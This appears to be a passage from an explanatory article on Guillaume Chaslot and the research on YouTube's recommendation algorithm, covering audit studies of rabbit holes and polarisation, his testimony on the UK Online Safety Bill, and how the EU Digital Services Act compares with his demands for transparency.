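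A team at New York University, including Brown, studied real people logged in to their own accounts. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* reports the first results, from 527 Americans in autumn 2020. The team assigned each person a starting video and a rule, such as always clicking the third recommendation, and a browser extension recorded what YouTube offered over 20 steps. Because participants couldn't choose which videos to click, their tastes affected the results only through the history YouTube already had.

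Fourteen of them, about 3%, ended up in what the team called a rabbit hole. Their recommendations had become narrow in range and more liberal or more conservative than 95% of all those in the study. "Extreme" here is relative to what other participants saw, so the result doesn't mean that YouTube led 3% of people to extremist propaganda. The participants were recruited through Facebook advertisements and were not a representative sample. Brown nevertheless told The Markup that such cases were "a very concerning outlier", because 3% of YouTube's audience is a very large number of people.

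*Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Brown, Bisbee and colleagues, 2026), the team's published version, covers 1,639 people and adds a group who could click whatever interested them. Republicans received more conservative recommendations than others only in that group, which suggests that their own choices caused the difference. In both groups, YouTube recommended videos similar to the one on screen. The recommendations became narrower and drifted towards moderately conservative videos for everyone, but on average they did not become more extreme.

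The researchers could not say whether the algorithm or the supply of videos caused that drift. Its direction may also depend on the method used to measure it. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, used automated users with six political profiles and found that recommendations leaned left instead.

The most direct test of amplification is *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took the viewing records of 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right channels, and gave each record to four automated accounts. All four watched the person's first 60 videos. One then watched the person's next 60, while the other three picked from YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The videos those three watched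 were less partisan on average than the person's own next 60, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

This result is evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes unwilling people toward extreme videos. However, the real viewers had also seen recommendations and may have picked the most partisan ones. The experiment compares their choices with automatically following the algorithm's recommendations, so it cannot show what they would have watched on a site without any. The viewing records also date from 2021 and 2022, well after YouTube's 2019 change.

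*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2022) reports that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to the real users in the study. When it did, the users often already subscribed to those channels.

### Whether recommendations change opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what people believed, which none of these audits did. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a site that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three of the experiments, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose more videos from lists of four. For some people, three of the four options took the same side as the video they had just watched, while others saw an even split.

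The slanted lists changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals, and 12 points lower among conservatives, than with balanced lists. The only clear shifts in policy opinions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in one experiment and both in the conservative direction. In the fourth experiment, people who watched increasingly extreme videos changed their views no more than those who watched a steady series. Whether the first video was liberal or conservative did have a small effect on moderates, so the method could detect persuasion.

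This is strong evidence that slanted recommendations don't quickly radicalise typical users, but it is less informative about the people Chaslot worried about most. The sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes and covered ordinary policy questions, whereas the man he met on the bus in 2014 was absorbed in a single conspiracy theory. Liu and colleagues accept that long exposure might have an effect, that a small group might be more susceptible, and that YouTube's earlier system might have been worse.

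Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, followed people for longer, surveying 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. They asked, among other things, whether people would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their cause. They then compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with those of 286 whose answers had stayed about the same. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. However, their exposure to both fell during the year, which is inconsistent with a steady move toward angrier videos.

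The study also bears on Chaslot's argument that success on YouTube encourages people to upload more of the same. Chandio and Nithyanand found that changes in what channels produced mostly came before changes in what people watched. For anger, however, channels' content and audiences' viewing influenced each other among the channels favoured by the group that became more extreme. The researchers had no record of what YouTube recommended to these viewers, so they could not tell whether its algorithm had rewarded the angrier videos.

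## Fellowships, advisory roles and work on regulation in France and Europe

YouTube knows how often it recommends each video and how many people then watch it, while outside researchers have to estimate this from samples. Since at least 2018, Chaslot has campaigned for the company to publish these figures, first through AlgoTransparency and later before legislators. He also took a job with a French government service that analyses online platforms.

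### Mozilla, the Center for Humane Technology and AlgoTransparency's advisers

Chaslot held a fellowship from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. According to the Mozilla Foundation, he used it to explore how algorithms affect society and to help people understand when algorithms work for or against them. Mozilla gives no dates, but EU DisinfoLab wrote that the fellowship was supporting AlgoTransparency at about the time *The Social Dilemma* came out in 2020. AlgoTransparency refers to the fellowship in the past tense.

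Before the fellowship, the project had relied on small grants. According to EU DisinfoLab, it was then monitoring more than 800 information channels on YouTube, as well as Facebook, Google's autocomplete suggestions and Twitter's trending topics. It worked mainly with journalists, because the tool was complicated and Chaslot had to spend time explaining it. He wanted to hire a team and make the data usable by fact-checkers, researchers and the platforms' own employees. He thought many of those employees did not want to look at the problem.

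The team remained small. AlgoTransparency's website lists one colleague, Sophie Monnier, who also taught deep learning and cloud computing, and three advisers:

- Hany Farid, a professor at Berkeley and a specialist in digital forensics, who often testifies on platform regulation.
- Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of Berkeley's CITRIS Policy Lab.
- Camille François, chief innovation officer at Graphika, where she led research on cyber conflict, and a Mozilla fellow herself.

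Farid co-wrote the 2020 study of conspiracy videos with Chaslot. The website does not explain what Nonnecke and François did for the project.

It also lists Chaslot as an adviser to the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit co-founded by the former Google employee Tristan Harris, but gives no dates or duties. Harris and Chaslot appear in *The Social Dilemma*, a film in which former employees of technology companies criticise products they helped to build. The film brought Chaslot's argument to a far larger audience than his data had reached, but it added no measurements.

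EU DisinfoLab credits AlgoTransparency with "enormous impact" but says its effect on the platforms is harder to judge. Chaslot told the organisation that YouTube had changed its algorithm 30 times to fix the problems he had raised about terrorist videos in 2017, though it had not acted on the flat-earth videos. He is the only source for that number. Governments and advertisers were also pressing YouTube about terrorist videos that year, so the changes may have had little to do with him.

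### What he asks of platforms

Chaslot explained his main demand to MIT Technology Review with an example. Someone searches for the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and finds a video with 2.5 million views. The public can't tell from the view count whether YouTube recommended the video 50 million times, or recommended it 500,000 times while people shared it among themselves.

If each recommendation leads to at most one view, 50 million recommendations produced at most one view for every twenty, so YouTube would have kept offering the video to people who mostly ignored it. In the other case, recommendations could account for at most a fifth of the views, and at least two million came from elsewhere, such as searches or links. The number of recommendations therefore sets only an upper limit on how many views they produced. Even a video recommended 50 million times could have drawn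 most of its viewers from links, so researchers would also need to know how many people clicked on the recommendations.

Chaslot expanded on the demand on 14 October 2021 in evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill, transcribed in *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). The bill, which became law in 2023, gave a regulator power over how platforms handle harmful material. He was one of at least 50 witnesses, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *5Rights responds to the Joint Committee's report on the Online Safety Bill*.

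Chaslot told the committee that YouTube already tells channel owners how often it has promoted them, so it could give a regulator the same figures for every channel and topic. He wanted YouTube to publish as much as possible and to give the regulator whatever it had good reason to keep from the public. He particularly wanted figures for videos that YouTube later removed, which he said made up 0.17% of what people watched, or about a billion hours a year. That total looks too high. If people watch a billion hours a day, 0.17% comes to about 620 million hours a year, and less if the removed videos were shorter than average. Even so, nobody outside YouTube knew how many of those hours came from recommendations.

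He advised the regulator to examine what an algorithm recommends rather than its code, since the code is the company's intellectual property and matters less than the results. Later in the session he made one exception, saying the regulator should find out what each algorithm maximises, because that usually follows from the company's business model.

The bill required companies to assess their own risks. Chaslot welcomed this but doubted that they would look hard for problems they would then have to fix. People inside the platforms had told him that the companies responded to public pressure and did not look for harms themselves. He wanted regulators, researchers and civil society to make assessments too. He also warned that if regulators demanded all of a company's internal research, the company would have a reason to do less. To avoid this, Laura Edelson, a New York University researcher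 testifying beside him, proposed that platforms open their public data to outsiders, who could then do the research themselves.

Chaslot proposed fining platforms based on how many views of a harmful video came from their recommendations. When the MP Suzanne Webb asked how quickly platforms would take harmful videos down, he replied that speed matters little if the algorithm is promoting a video heavily. He gave the example of a video by the YouTube star Logan Paul, filmed in a Japanese forest known for suicides, which had reached 6 million views in a day. He argued that a fine based on recommended views would push a company to act before any regulator noticed. It would also do less damage to free speech than a fine for leaving videos online, because the company could stop recommending a doubtful video without deleting it.

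This distinction is weaker than he suggested. He told the committee that recommendations produce more than 70% of views on YouTube, though YouTube's own figure, about 70%, was for viewing time. If he is right, a creator whose videos YouTube stops recommending could lose most of their audience, and a company afraid of fines would have reason to demote lawful videos along with harmful ones. Chaslot recognised a similar danger with deletion, saying that excessive penalties lead companies to remove too much. His scheme also needs someone to decide which videos count as harmful.

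He had already argued that platforms should be responsible for content they promote widely, in a question-and-answer session reported in TNW's *Algorithm researcher says ‘lying on YouTube is still a profitable business’* (2020). Since 1996, American law has shielded websites from most liability for what their users post. Chaslot called this a loophole for recommendations: "If you promote someone 1 billion times, you should be responsible as a publisher." In the same session, he credited YouTube with keeping most false English-language news about the coronavirus out of its recommendations. But he said that in France, a man who claimed the virus was man-made had drawn nearly a million views in a few days.

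Chaslot also wants users to have control over recommendations. He told TNW that YouTube's recommendations "zoom in" on a subject, but that an algorithm could just as well "zoom out" and help people discover new subjects, as he had tried to do at Google.

### How the Digital Services Act compares

The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) in October 2022, and the law has applied in full since 17 February 2024, according to Arcom, France's media regulator. The Conseil d’État's *Régulation des réseaux sociaux à l’heure européenne* gives an earlier date, 25 August 2023, because the largest platforms, including YouTube, had to comply first. The law covers much of what Chaslot asked for, but often in a weaker or less public form.

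| Chaslot's demand | The DSA's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish how often YouTube recommends each video, channel and topic | Platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions (Article 27). They need not publish counts. |
| Give users more control | Where a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them easily (Article 27). The largest platforms must offer at least one option without profiling (Article 38). |
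| Let outsiders assess the risks | The largest platforms assess their own risks every year, including those from recommender systems (Article 34). Independent auditors check their compliance (Article 37). |
| Give data to regulators and researchers | Regulators can demand data, and approved researchers can request it to study systemic risks in the EU (Article 40). |
| Base fines on recommended views | Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Articles 52 and 74), with no link to recommended views. |

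The widest gap is in public disclosure. YouTube could meet Article 27 by explaining that it takes viewing history and popularity into account, without revealing whether it had recommended the Parkland video 500,000 times or 50 million. Approved researchers might find out under the European Commission's detailed rules on data access, which took effect on 29 October 2025. A successful request could supply the baseline that Chaslot's 2016 election data lacked. But researchers must first show that their study concerns a systemic risk, and the data do not become public.

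The option without profiling addresses a different problem from the one Chaslot measured. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests. AlgoTransparency's program had no viewing history, so it recorded roughly what YouTube shows a viewer it has no data on, and it still found conspiracy videos. Someone who turns profiling off no longer gets recommendations based on their past activity, but the system can still recommend whatever keeps the average viewer watching longest.

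It is also unclear how well anyone checks these controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compares the audits that platforms have to commission under the DSA. At YouTube, the accounting firm EY changed the settings, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that users' choices had an effect. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach. *Beyond the Checkbox* criticises the audits for overlooking how people experience the controls. The YouTube test was stronger, but a setting can change the recommendations without giving people what they wanted from it.

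Like the British bill, the DSA has companies make the first assessment of their own risks, so Chaslot's doubt about incentives applies to both. The largest platforms also pay for their own audits. However, regulators can find out what an algorithm maximises, because Article 40 lets them require an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic.

This overlap is not evidence that Chaslot influenced the law. The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, ten months before he gave evidence to the British committee, and researchers commonly demanded access to data. Edelson and the third witness that day, Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, also asked for it.

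### His post at PEReN and his latest statements

The Mozilla Foundation lists Chaslot as a senior scientific expert in AI and data science at PEReN, the French state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. The government set up PEReN in 2020 within the Directorate General for Enterprise. France's Ministry of Culture describes it as a data-science centre that analyses how platforms work so that ministries and independent authorities can adapt their rules or introduce new ones.

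Mozilla does not give the dates of Chaslot's post at PEReN or describe his work there. The British committee listed him in October 2021 only as AlgoTransparency's founder, which suggests that he joined PEReN later, though witnesses do not always give every affiliation. Mozilla's text lists DiResta at the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she was working at the time of the hearing. The text therefore probably dates from the early 2020s and cannot establish where Chaslot works in 2026.

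PEReN helped French officials prepare and negotiate legislation in 2022, the year the EU adopted the DSA, according to its *Rapport d’activité 2022*, but this does not show that Chaslot took part. That report and the *Rapport d’activité 2023* both say that they omit some projects, or cannot describe them precisely, for confidentiality reasons, so some of his work at PEReN may never become public.

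Chaslot does not seem to have testified to France's other major inquiry of the period, a commission on disinformation led by the sociologist Gérald Bronner in 2021 and 2022. Its published minutes, *Sommaire des PV d'auditions*, cover sessions with Google, Facebook and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, but none with him. The commission did hear his adviser François, four days after Chaslot gave evidence to the British committee. She spoke mainly about foreign interference, and said that Google had shared less information about it than any other large American platform and had been the last to share it.

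The British hearing is also Chaslot's most recent dated public statement on these subjects. He told the committee that YouTube had improved a great deal on terrorist content but still steered people towards more partisan channels, such as Fox News and MSNBC rather than CNN. He acknowledged that no data showed how far it did so. He was more worried about TikTok because its videos are short, so children make many more choices in an hour than on YouTube and the algorithm learns their tastes faster.

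Asked whether the algorithm or features such as autoplay did more to shape behaviour, he said both mattered but the algorithm scared him more. He reasoned that people design the features and can think about their effects, whereas an algorithm keeps improving by itself and "can get much smarter than a human" at finding what someone will click on. His one broader prediction about AI, made in the TNW session of March 2020, was that "AIs will help people achieve their full potential." He made both remarks before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.
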